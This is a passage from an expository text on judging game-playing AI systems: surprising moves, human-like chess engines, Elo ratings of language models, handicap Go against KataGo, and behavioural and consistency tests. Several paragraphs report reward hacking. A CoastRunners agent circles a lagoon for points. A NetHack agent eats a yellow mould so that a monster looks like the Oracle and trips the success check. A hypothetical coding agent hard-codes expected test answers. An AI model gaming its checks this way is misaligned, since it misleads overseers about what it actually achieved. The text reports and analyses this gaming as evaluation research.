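Sceptics can accept that move 37 was good and still argue that the surprise showed more about the professionals of 2016 than about AlphaGo, since a rule of thumb taught to beginners had turned out to be too strict. They can also point out that commentators went from suspecting an error to praising a masterpiece within hours, mostly because AlphaGo won.

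Game 5 supports this second complaint. Hassabis wrote that an early AlphaGo move in that game looked like a mistake but could have been a creative and effective new move. One commentator compared move 48 to the mistake that had lost game 4. If experts can't tell a blunder from an innovation until they see the result, their impression that a move is brilliant adds little evidence beyond the result.

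People may also have changed what they meant by "creative" to fit AlphaGo's win in 2016. Before then, people often said computers could not master Go because they lacked intuition. After the win, many concluded that AlphaGo must have intuition, although nobody had defined intuition well enough to check.

Silver's reasonable answer is that good ideas survive after the excitement fades. Dharna and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, who found that human players had improved since superhuman Go programs appeared. If "creative" means new and valuable, move 37 qualifies, though it is probably a less impressive example than its reputation suggests. That doesn't settle whether the move also took insight, in the sense that psychologists use for people and animals.

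### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

Strong players ought to surprise weaker ones. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that if he could predict exactly how a better chess player would move, he would be at least as good, because he could play whatever move the better player would make in his position. So a spectator who believes that Kasparov is a far stronger player than they are should expect not to foresee many of his moves.

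In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that calling a player strong means something even when a spectator can't predict the moves, because the spectator can still predict the outcome. He gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't tell which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he can be fairly sure that they will end up at the airport.

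A champion's moves can surprise a spectator far more than the win does, as measured in bits. Suppose the spectator considers eight moves equally likely on each of the champion's 40 turns. Each move then adds three bits of surprise, for a total of 120 bits over the game. If the spectator gave the champion a 90% chance of winning, the win adds only about 0.15 bits.

An impostor who picked each move at random from the spectator's eight candidates would also cause three bits of surprise per move, but the spectator would have no reason to expect the impostor to beat a grandmaster. The champion's moves reliably lead to a win, even though the spectator can't predict them either.

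On this view, move 37 is evidence of skill mainly because it came from a system that kept winning. Deep Blue's rook move in game 1 was at least as puzzling, and Deep Blue lost immediately. The argument also explains why a good move can look wrong to an expert, but it doesn't imply that moves that look wrong are usually good.

Yudkowsky's test requires the spectator to know what the player is trying to achieve. This is easy in chess and Go, because the designers reward only winning. In many other games, designers reward a score that only roughly matches what they want.

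### Surprise from a loophole in the score

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the people who built or studied them. The collection illustrates several ways a system can score well without doing what its designers intended. It can't show how common such surprises are, because the researchers chose the cases for being surprising.

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People understand that the aim is to finish ahead of the other boats. The game also gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used these points as the reward, assuming that a program that scored well would also race well.

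The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It drove in circles, timing each lap to hit them as they came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players without needing to finish the course.

The second case comes from NetHack, a text-based game from 1987 in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. One research task asks a program to reach the Oracle, a character found somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. This normally takes fighting, navigation and careful use of supplies, and earlier methods had often failed. Klissarov and colleagues trained a program with extra rewards based on a language model's judgments of what counts as progress in the game. It succeeded 40% of the time, more often than any earlier method.

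The researchers watched the games and saw that the program was staying on the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mould, killed it and ate it. Eating the mould makes the player's character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance at random, and eventually one looks like the Oracle. The success check only tested whether an Oracle symbol was next to the player, so it recorded a win.

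Both programs showed some skill. Circling the lagoon takes good timing, and finding the mould takes more exploration than earlier programs had managed, which may be why none of them had discovered the trick. But someone who saw only the scores would have credited the programs with skill at racing and dungeon-crawling, which they had not shown.

Observers could correct the mistake by watching the games, without having to look inside the networks. This supports judging systems by their outputs, as long as the judge looks at more than the score. This doubt applies less to AlphaGo, since the aim of Go is to win.

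### How Maia imitates human mistakes

Another way to judge a program is by whether it plays like a person. Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that few people in a Turing test would guess that a computer had played White in game 2 of Kasparov's match. But they already knew that a computer had played White, and a fair test needs judges who don't know which player is the computer.

Chess sites have long offered weakened engines for ordinary players, usually by limiting how far the engine searches or making it choose a worse move now and then. These engines often don't seem human, because they calculate brilliantly for ten moves and then give away a piece for no visible reason.

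The chess network Maia is trained to predict the move a person actually played, whether or not it was good. Microsoft Research's *The human side of AI for chess* describes how researchers at the University of Toronto, Microsoft Research and Cornell University built it by adapting the Leela Chess Zero framework and replacing self-play with human games from the site Lichess. Maia has nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, and each learned from 12 million games between players in its band.

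Maia picks up human mistakes by learning to predict human moves, without anyone programming them in. If players rated around 1100 tend to overlook a certain kind of threat, the right prediction is a move that ignores it, so the network learns to play such moves. Maia also plays without a tree search, which might have found the threat and corrected the error.

The researchers tested the predictions on positions from other human games. They left out each player's first ten moves, which are often memorised, and moves made in a rush. Maia matched the human move 46% to 52% of the time, depending on the version and the players. Versions of Stockfish with limited search depth matched it about 35% to 40% of the time. Each version of Maia was most accurate for players near the rating it had trained on.

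Many human mistakes evidently follow patterns. In this experiment, when a player made a gross blunder, such as leaving the queen to be taken for free, Maia predicted that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time. This would have been impossible if weak players were simply strong players who made random errors.

The patterns even differ between individuals. The researchers trained a personal version of Maia for each of 400 players, then tested the versions on sets of ten games, each set played by one of the 400. For 86% of the sets, the version that best predicted the moves was that player's own. Moves therefore carry a good deal of information about who made them, though a human opponent may not be able to read it.

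### A Turing test in chess

In *Turing Tests in Chess*, Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024) asked 24 chess players to judge whether their opponent was a person or a machine. The participants were club-level amateurs on average, but their ratings varied widely. Each played two games against each of four opponents: a person rated about 1136 on Lichess, the version of Maia trained on games by players rated around 1100, Stockfish at level 4 of 20, and Stockfish at full strength.

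The researchers tried to remove the easy clues. Every game began from a different, roughly equal position after nine moves, so neither side could rely on a memorised opening. The experimenter entered the opponent's moves at a fixed pace of about ten seconds per move, because instant replies can reveal an engine. Participants thought aloud as they played and gave their verdict after each game. They did not know how many of their opponents would be human.

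| Opponent | Verdict "human" | Verdict "engine" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 34 of 48 | 14 of 48 | 71% |
| Maia | 33 of 48 | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| Weakened Stockfish | 18 of 48 | 30 of 48 | 63% |
| Full Stockfish | 12 of 48 | 36 of 48 | 75% |

Participants called Maia human almost exactly as often as they called the real person human. Overall, they were right in 115 of 192 games (60%). Always answering "engine" would have scored 75%, because three of the four opponents were engines, but participants had no way of knowing that.

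Participants mostly looked for mistakes, taking blunders and missed tactics as signs of a person and cold precision as a sign of a machine. They often recognised weakened Stockfish by moves that served no visible purpose, and they used words such as "strange" and "weird" more often in those games. But some participants took the human opponent's errors as proof of a low-level engine, and some took weakened Stockfish's errors as proof of a person. They were about equally confident whichever opponent they faced.

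Stronger players seemed better at recognising full Stockfish but more likely to mistake Maia for a person. With only 24 participants, neither trend was statistically significant. Eisma and colleagues suggest that the stronger players were better at recognising human-like moves but did not realise that an engine could produce them.

They conclude that in a game where computers are superhuman, a Turing test measures whether the machine can make the kind of poor moves people make, not necessarily how intelligent it is. This fits the table, where the strongest opponent passed least often and the machine that passed most often was one that participants usually beat.

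Eisma and colleagues also note that the opponents differed in strength as well as style, so participants could have done fairly well by calling every strong opponent a machine and every weak one a person. This matters most for full Stockfish, which no human could match. The comparison between Maia and the human opponent is less affected because the two were similar in strength. But it rests on one human opponent and 48 games for each, so a small difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

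As with Centaur, the language model trained on human decisions, even a perfect result would not show that Maia thinks like a person. Its makers trained it to match human moves, so they should expect a convincing human style if the training worked. An unplanned resemblance, such as the joseki that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered, would be more informative. In that case, people and the program had probably both found something that works in Go.

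### Puzzles designed to surprise

The surprise of Move 37 was unplanned, but in *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025), Feng, Veeriah and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to produce surprise on purpose. They first trained networks to generate chess positions resembling the puzzles on Lichess, then trained them further with rewards for counter-intuitive puzzles with a single solution.

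One paper measured counter-intuitiveness with a chess engine. Roughly, a solution counts as counter-intuitive if a shallow search rejects it and a deeper search shows that it wins. This improves on measuring surprise in bits, because a random bad move would fail the deeper search. But a shallow search only approximates human intuition, because people find some short sequences hard to see, such as those that start with a quiet retreat.

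The generator was also rewarded for variety and realistic positions. Without these rewards, it could have collected its reward by repeating one good trick or by filling the board with pieces in arrangements that would never occur in a game, much as the CoastRunners program did by circling its lagoon.

Before the reward training, 0.22% of the generated positions met the researchers' standard for counter-intuitive puzzles. Afterwards, 2.5% did, slightly more than the 2.1% of the Lichess puzzles that met it.

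Human experts then rated a selection of the generated puzzles as more creative, enjoyable and counter-intuitive than puzzles from a book, and close to classic compositions. The researchers also put together a booklet for the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler and the puzzle expert Amatzia Avni. All three praised its creativity.

These judgements are good evidence that the whole process can produce puzzles that experts enjoy, but weaker evidence of what the generator can do alone. An engine had checked the solutions and people had chosen the puzzles for the booklet, so the specialists never saw the hundreds of dull positions generated for each good one. Human composers also throw away most of their ideas, but they do the rejecting themselves and can usually explain why a solution is hard to find. In a fairer comparison, the generator would pick its own best puzzles without an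 engine's help.

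## Match results and ratings

Match results are the least subjective evidence about a game-playing system. Experts argued over whether AlphaGo's moves were brilliant or mistaken, but nobody disputed who had won. Results are also relative, since a win only shows that one player did better than another on one occasion, under one set of rules. The winner may have been strong, or lucky, or facing a weak opponent. Rating systems reduce the role of luck by pooling many games, and allow for weak opponents by using those opponents' results against other players.

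### The Elo formula

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess federations use. Each player has a number, *R*, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the score:

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player rated 400 points above its opponent has an expected score of about 0.91.

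Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle run Game Arena, a platform on which language models play games against each other. These models are general systems rather than specialised optimisers, but the arithmetic is the same. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 1647.7 points and GPT-6 Astra at 1436.6 in its November 2026 chess table. The difference is 211.1, so Gemini's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.528)), or about 77%. The formula doesn't separate wins from draws, so over 100 games that score could mean 77 wins and 23 losses, or 60 wins, 34 draws and 6 losses.

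The 77% comes from the set of ratings that best fits all the chess results, 8,838 games among 39 models, not only the games between these two. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's rating will be well above C's even if they have hardly played each other. This works as long as strength is a single quantity.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier poker tournament among ten models in which GPT-5 mini lost far more chips than any other model. It lost seven of its nine pairings by wide margins, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which finished above it. No single list of ratings can predict both results.

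### Where the scale starts

Gemini's rating of 1647.7 in the table doesn't mean that it plays as well as a human with a federation rating of 1650, who is a decent club player. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged. Plomecka and colleagues set the weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to zero. If they removed it, the next weakest, Claude Opus 4.6 at 50.3, would become the new zero, and every remaining model's rating would fall by 50.3 points with no new games played.

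Comparing the models with people requires games that connect the two groups. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues partly did this by matching their models against several levels of Stockfish and using the levels' approximate ratings on a list for chess engines. They warn that this is less reliable for models outside the range of those levels, and ratings on an engine list aren't directly comparable with human ratings. The searchless chess network of Ruoss and colleagues earned its rating of 2895 in games against people on Lichess, so it can be compared with other Lichess ratings for fast games.

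### One pair of models, several gaps

A rating also belongs to one game. Here is the same pair of models in three games and on Game Arena's combined scale, which gives ten games equal weight:

| Game | Gemini 4 Carbon | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1647.7 | 1436.6 | 77% |
| Checkers | 1375.0 | 1328.0 | 57% |
| Dots and boxes | 994.5 | 693.0 | 85% |
| Ten games combined | 424.1 | 313.3 | 65% |

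Combined ratings can put two systems in the opposite order from their ratings in a particular game. Claude Opus 5 is slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on the combined scale, at 248.2 to 221.8. In chess, Sol is rated 1134.2 and Opus 5 is rated 692.6, so Sol should score about 93% against Opus 5.

The rules of the contest also affect ratings. In the earlier chess tournament, the models received each position as text, without a list of legal moves, and lost the game if they failed to produce a legal move in four attempts. The weakest models often needed more than ten retries in a game, so their low ratings may partly reflect losing track of the pieces, not only bad plans. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on the games of individual grandmasters and used a stricter rule, under which one illegal move lost the game. The same network could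 get quite different ratings under the two rules.

### Measuring the quality of moves

A result reduces a whole game to one number, so it takes many games to measure a player. Scoring every move gives more information per game. The usual method is to have a strong engine evaluate the best available move and the move played, and record the difference in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The average of these differences over many moves is the player's average centipawn loss.

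A pawn matters less to someone who is already winning easily, so analysts often convert evaluations into winning chances. Frisoni and colleagues use a formula from Lichess, where *c* is the evaluation in centipawns:

winning chance = 100% / (1 + e^(−0.00368*c*))

Losing a pawn reduces a player's chance of winning from 50% to about 41% if the position was equal, but only from 95% to 93% if the player was eight pawns ahead.

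Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used Stockfish to make a similar conversion throughout their chess games. The models were roughly level in the opening, and the stronger ones gained their lead in the middle of the game, which win rates alone could not have shown.

All these figures depend on the reference engine. If a player finds an idea beyond the engine's search, the engine scores it as a mistake. In game 2, Deep Blue rated the queen move highest until it searched one level deeper, so the same program with slightly less time would have marked Deep Blue's famous bishop move as an error. An engine is also unreliable for rating players stronger than itself, because every disagreement counts against the player. And it assumes that the opponent will reply well, but against a human, a slightly inferior move that sets a difficult problem may be the better choice.

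Solved games avoid most of this. With perfect play, checkers is a draw and the first player wins at Connect Four, while endgame tablebases give the result of every chess position with up to seven pieces. An evaluator can count how often a player's move preserves the best available result. This measure is coarse, because in a drawn checkers position every move that keeps the draw is equally correct, even if one gives the opponent ten ways to go wrong and another gives none. A player could therefore score perfectly and still fail to beat many weaker opponents.

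### Good moves that don't win games

A system can find a good move and still fail to win the game. Chai, Peng and Xiong tested this in October 2026 in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, using XiangqiBench, a set of 119 Chinese chess (xiangqi) endgames in which the side to move can force checkmate. Twelve language models each played every position three times against a strong engine. In the easier of two settings, the models saw the updated board and the legal moves after every turn. They could also try out a line on a copy of the board, but had to supply both sides' moves themselves.

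The researchers had stored an engine's preferred first move for each position. In the easier setting, the models played that move in 26.1% of attempts, compared with 3.3% for random choice. Only 13.9% of the attempts that began this way ended in a win. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, played the stored move in 45.1% of its attempts and won 22.1%. GPT-5.5 won only 9.0%, although it played the stored move almost as often (42.9%), so the two models would have scored about the same on a test of first moves alone.

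Some of this gap arises because the winning side must find several moves in a row, five in the median position. A player who found each of the four moves after the first 61% of the time would find all four about 14% of the time (0.61^4). So the low conversion rate doesn't imply that the models played worse after the first move.

There is some evidence, though, that the models often hadn't calculated the whole sequence. About a third of the lines they tried out broke off at an illegal move. In roughly half of the cases the researchers could compare, the engine's reply differed from the one the model had predicted.

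Winning a position once did not reliably predict winning it again. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 46 of the positions at least once but only seven of them in all three attempts.

The stored move was one engine's choice, and in some positions another first move may also force mate. This probably mattered little, since attempts that began with a different move succeeded only 0.8% of the time. The models are also no longer the strongest. Gemini 3.1 Pro is 333 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon in the November chess table. A specialised engine would presumably win nearly all these endgames, because it runs a new search on every turn. Its correct first move is therefore much better evidence that its later moves will also be correct.

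### Optimization power

Ratings and centipawns make sense only within a game. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed a measure that could in theory apply to anything that pursues a goal. List the possible outcomes in order of the system's preferences, then count those that are at least as good as the outcome it achieved:

optimization power in bits = log₂(all outcomes / outcomes at least as good)

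If a chess position has 32 legal moves and a perfect judge ranks them with no ties, picking the best move exerts log₂(32/1), or five bits, of optimization power. Picking the fourth-best exerts three bits, and picking the worst exerts none. A terrible random move exerts almost none, however surprising it is, because nearly every alternative is at least as good.

The answer depends on how one counts the outcomes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, describes them in terms of a default distribution, which specifies how likely each outcome would be if the system did nothing or took some default action. If the default is random play and draws are impossible, a random player beats another random player about half the time, so a win against one is worth one bit. A random player would almost never beat KataGo, so a win against it is worth a very large number of bits.

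A reader commenting under *Measuring Optimization Power* used checkers to consider the argument that a problem requires no optimization power if it can be solved as mechanically as water runs downhill. Checkers would then require none, since a program can now play it correctly from the starting position. By contrast, Yudkowsky's formula implies that a perfect checkers program scores as high as any player can, because only the outcome counts. A chess tablebase would also get the maximum score in every endgame it covers.

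The measure therefore doesn't capture breadth. Two programs can exert the same number of bits of optimization on a standard Go board and perform very differently on a larger one. Yudkowsky didn't treat the number as a measure of intelligence. His next essay, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, divides optimization power by the resources the system needed, and its title adds the requirement of working across domains.

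Taking resources into account makes a large difference to comparisons, even within one game. In the November chess table, GPT-6 Astra is only 38 points ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash, which gives it an expected score of about 55% against Flash. But Astra cost about 31 cents per move and Flash about 1.2 cents.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The best Go programs are hard to rate against people because people almost never win an even game. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 result against an earlier AlphaGo raises the same difficulty. Elo's formula gives an expected score of 100% only when the rating gap is infinite. With a gap of about 600 points, the stronger side's expected score would be 97%, and it would win 100 independent games in a row about 5% of the time. The gap was probably larger than 600 points, but the score is consistent with any larger gap.

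A handicap makes the measurement possible by giving the weaker player a head start. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, starting each with two extra stones. He had five hours per game plus overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, computer analysis put his starting advantage at about 18.5 points and his chance of winning at 99%.

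| Date | Result | Moves | KataGo's gain on the starting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 | The whole lead |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 | 14 points |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 | 7 points |

KataGo gained ground in all three games, including the two it lost. The last column is only a rough guide to what would have happened in even games, since a player with a big lead can give up points for safety. Still, the column fits Shin's view before the match that beating such a program in an even game was currently impossible.

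The 99% figure is a misleading forecast for Shin. It comes from engines that learned mostly by playing themselves, so it roughly describes how often a player of their strength would win from that position. Shin lost the first game. In an interview for Seoul Shinmun's *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), he said he had never won with two stones in practice either, even against a weaker version of KataGo with less time.

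Three games is also a very small sample. If Shin's true chance had been 30% per game, he would still have won at least two of the three about 22% of the time. He told The Korea Times he wasn't confident that he would beat KataGo consistently with this handicap. Before the match, some analysts thought a human might need six stones. That now looks too pessimistic, but the result is compatible with a fair handicap of two stones or somewhat more.

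Shin's method wouldn't transfer easily to an even game. In game 3, he avoided complicated fights and protected his lead. He thought it helped that KataGo did not take more risks when behind. He said in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *AI의 ‘완벽함’ 이긴 ‘인간 자유의지’* that defending would hardly win an even game, where he would have to fight and create complications. The match tested how well he could hold a large lead, which is not the skill he would need most without the extra stones.

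### What a rating can predict

Plomecka and colleagues describe their ratings as conditional on the models and games they included. A rating supports predictions about results against similar opponents under the same rules, which is usually enough for choosing a chess engine or pairing players in a tournament. It doesn't support predictions about unusual opponents. For example, KataGo has lost to programs trained solely to beat it, which there was no reason to expect from its rating.

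Changed rules are just as much of a problem for ratings. The imaginary Go programs A and B both scored 60% against club players on the standard board, which puts each about 70 points above them. On the 21 × 21 board, which has two more lines in each direction, B's 57% puts it 49 points above the same players, while A's 5% puts it 512 points below them, a fall of about 580 points.

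## Tests that change the game or the position

The two imaginary Go programs, A and B, looked equally good until someone enlarged the board. Harding and Sharadin suggest that changing the input in this way can help distinguish competence from a close fit to the training conditions. The tester predicts how a player who understands the game would respond to the change, then runs the test and compares the result with the prediction. The prediction has to come first because people can find a reason for almost any result once they have seen it.

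### Equal scores from different strategies

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, make the general case for such tests. They are concerned that two agents can earn the same reward by different means, and that the difference can't be seen from the reward. For example, two coding agents might both make a faulty program pass its tests, one by writing the expected answers into the code and the other by fixing the bug.

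They also give a definition. Let *M* be the usual score and φ the property the tester cares about. If two strategies have the same *M* but different φ, the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test is a further measurement, *T*, that separates them:

if φ(A) ≠ φ(B), then *T*(A) ≠ *T*(B)

For the two Go programs, *M* is the win rate on the standard board, φ is whether the program places stones based on their distance from the edge, and *T* is the win rate on the larger board.

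The definition requires *T* to differ when φ differs, but *T* may also differ for other reasons, so a bad result on a changed game doesn't necessarily mean that the property is missing.

A good result can also mislead. Cherep and colleagues cite work by Raffin and others that compared trained walking controllers for simulated robots with simple oscillators that repeat a fixed rhythm. The oscillators were competitive on the usual benchmarks. Under sensor noise, the trained controllers got much worse, but the oscillators kept working because they didn't use the sensors, not because they had a better grasp of walking.

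Cherep and colleagues accept that ordinary benchmarks are effective when the score identifies the property of interest. They doubt that collecting several scores instead of one is enough, since two strategies can match on every score collected. That is true, but a result on a changed game is also a score, so the practical disagreement is mostly about which scores to collect.

### Atari games made easier

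Games for the Atari 2600 console are a standard test for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from the screen and the score. The best agents outscore people on every game in the standard set. Researchers usually test each agent on exactly the game it trained on.

In Pong, each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent's paddle follows the height of the ball, so an agent can win by watching that paddle instead of the ball. In the ordinary game, it is hard to tell which of the two an agent is watching.

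In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) separated them by making the opponent stand still after it returns the ball. A player who watches the ball should do at least as well as before. The researchers had no access to the games' source code, so they made the change by overwriting the console's memory while the game ran.

They made similar changes to other games and tested agents trained with PPO, a common algorithm. They also trained new agents on the changed games and asked people to play both versions.

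| Game and change | Agent, original game | Same agent, changed game | Agent trained on changed game | People, original | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Freeway: all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Boxing: only one arm works | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
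| Kangaroo: no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

The Pong agent had been winning comfortably, but it lost badly when its opponent became lazier. A new agent trained against the lazy opponent won easily, so the changed game was winnable. This is strong evidence that the original agent relied on the opponent's paddle.

The human scores are harder to interpret. People were poor at Pong to begin with, and the agent's score fell to about the same level. In Boxing, the agent lost nearly all its advantage but still outscored people in the one-armed version. So a large drop shows that an agent depended on something the tester changed, but not that it now plays worse than a person. Some human scores also come from as few as three people. People did better at Freeway when all the cars were painted one colour, but that change can hardly make the game easier, so the gain is probably due to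 practice or chance.

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who climbs to rescue her joey and can also score by punching monkeys. When the monkeys and falling coconuts were removed, people climbed safely to the top, but the agent trained on the original game scored nothing. An agent trained on the safe version also scored nothing, apparently because it never got far enough to earn its first reward. The first agent's score in the original game therefore came from something other than rescuing the joey, which a human player would take to be the point of the game.

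Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the work to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Most of the variations simplify the game. Earlier researchers had mostly tested agents on harder versions, where a drop in performance might only reflect the added difficulty. Difficulty is not a good explanation when an agent does worse on an easier version.

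Researchers tested several widely used kinds of agent on about 30 variations of 17 games, and every kind scored clearly lower overall on the variations than on the original games. For comparison, they recruited about 130 people online without selecting for skill at games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played one variation for 15 minutes.

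People did better on the variation in 13 of the 15 games, usually by a lot. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other agents' scores fell further.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that receive a list of the objects on the screen instead of its pixels. Colour changes barely affected them. Most still did much worse when the movement or the rules changed, but the performance of one type, which chooses its moves with decision trees, fell by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

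The paper's title goes well beyond this evidence. IMPALA still scored above expert human level on average on the changed games, so it had kept a good deal of its skill. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that these agents often learn rules tied to details of the training game, and that this can't be seen from their scores on that game.

### Chess puzzles and a very small network

A tester can also keep the positions the same and change everything else. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, did this with language models that other researchers had trained on chess and credited with understanding its rules. One of them, ChessGPT, has about 3 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns. Tang tested it on 300 puzzles, containing 600 positions in total, with a forced mate in one, two or three moves. He also tested RedPajama, the general language model that ChessGPT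 was made from.

Tang varied the help each model received. Some prompts stated how many moves away the mate was. Other runs allowed ten tries. Others allowed up to ten tries, with a chess engine rejecting bad answers and listing the legal alternatives.

| Condition | ChessGPT: right move | ChessGPT: legal move | RedPajama: right move | RedPajama: legal move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 27.9% | 83.7% | 1.2% | 19.3% |
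| One try, told the distance to mate | 30.5% | 81.0% | 0.5% | 3.1% |
| Ten tries | 58.7% | 99.5% | 2.0% | 50.8% |
| Up to ten tries with an engine's feedback | 33.8% | 98.3% | 21.2% | 95.3% |

The ChessGPT paper reported that telling the model the evaluation of the position raised its accuracy on checkmate puzzles from 26.5% to 71.4%. Tang found a gain of less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. His puzzles included longer mates, so this wasn't an exact replication, but it suggests that the original gain depended on the particular puzzles or wording. The same hint cut RedPajama's rate of legal moves from 19.3% to 3.1%, which should not happen to a player that knows the rules.

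RedPajama's improvement with an engine's feedback is very little evidence that it can play chess well. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, only one of which is right. After a failed first try, a program that picked at random from the engine's list nine times, with repeats allowed, would find the right move about 26% of the time, compared with 21.2% for RedPajama.

Tang's most telling comparison is with KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter network that he trained only on chess positions paired with their best moves. KinGPT cannot hold a conversation or explain a move. Its best version, trained mostly on puzzles, chose the right move in 84.6% of the positions. It also scored 70.3% on puzzles covering 20 themes, such as forks and pins, while C1-4B, a chess-trained language model with 4 billion parameters, scored 53.6% on a different sample of puzzles with the same themes.

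KinGPT's performance depended heavily on its training data. A version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions was right 81.7% of the time, while one trained on positions from Stockfish's games was right only 2.2% of the time and usually failed to produce a legal move. The second version also had only about 1/240 as many positions to learn from, so the results don't isolate the effect of training on puzzles rather than games.

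KinGPT is a narrow network that gets a high puzzle score, so such a score is poor evidence of a broad grasp of chess. But KinGPT's result doesn't show how ChessGPT gets its answers, so Tang's conclusion that pattern-matching largely explains the larger models' benchmark results is a little too strong. A better test would give all these models ordinary positions, which may have no winning move.

### Checks that need no right answer

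The Atari tests compare scores, and Tang's puzzles have known solutions. Neither is much help in judging a single evaluation by a superhuman program, because nobody knows the correct value. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) instead compare two of the program's answers.

They illustrate the idea with football. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. Any lower figure means that one of the two forecasts is wrong, even though nobody yet knows which. In general, the tester finds inputs that stand in some relation *P*, from which it follows that the right answers stand in some relation *Q*:

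*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) ⇒ *Q*(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …)

Here *f*(*x*) is the system's answer to input *x*. A single pair that breaks the rule proves an error.

Fluri and colleagues applied four such rules to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program trained by self-play. Leela's evaluations run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so a difference of 0.5 equals 25 percentage points of expected score.

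| What changes | Positions tested | Evaluations differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | Less than 0.01% |

The rotation rule needs a board without pawns or castling because those are the only parts of chess that depend on direction. Playing a forced move does not change a position's value, because the player had no choice. Playing the recommended move should change the evaluation little, since the evaluation is meant to assume good play. In one position from a master-level game, however, Leela put Black's winning chances at 68% and recommended a rook move that allowed White to force mate. After that move, Black's chances fell to zero.

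Such failures are rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is still about 180 large contradictions. More search reduced the number of failures only gradually, by a factor of between 3 and 6.6 for eight times as much search. Fluri and colleagues found inconsistencies in Stockfish too. According to a study of language models by Hu and colleagues, Méndez and others also found Stockfish inconsistent in a separate set of tests. When Martin and others repeated these tests with deeper searches and positions from real games, Stockfish was much more consistent.

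Leela is still a strong player despite these results. They suggest that its evaluation of a position depends partly on how the position usually looks, and that search corrects most of the resulting errors. Strong human players might well judge some rotated positions inconsistently too. Leela's good result on swapped sides may be partly due to its design. Its network receives the board from the viewpoint of the player to move, so the input is almost the same after a swap.

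Consistency alone doesn't show competence. A program that evaluated every position as 0 would pass all four checks and be useless at chess. The checks can expose errors, but only accuracy or results can show that consistent answers are good.

### One check by hand

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran similar checks on six language models. They asked each model to evaluate chess positions in centipawns, with positive numbers favouring White.

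In the original position, it is Black's move. Each side has two rooks and two knights. Black also has a queen, a bishop and seven pawns, while White has two bishops and five pawns. Black therefore has an extra queen and two extra pawns, but one bishop fewer.

Swapping the colours means reflecting the board from top to bottom, changing the colour of every piece, and giving the move to the other player. The black queen on e8 becomes a white queen on e1, the black king on e6 becomes a white king on e3, and the white king on d1 becomes a black king on d8. White now has exactly the advantage that Black had.

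The evaluation should keep its size and change its sign, so the two numbers should add up to zero. The sum's distance from zero measures the inconsistency.

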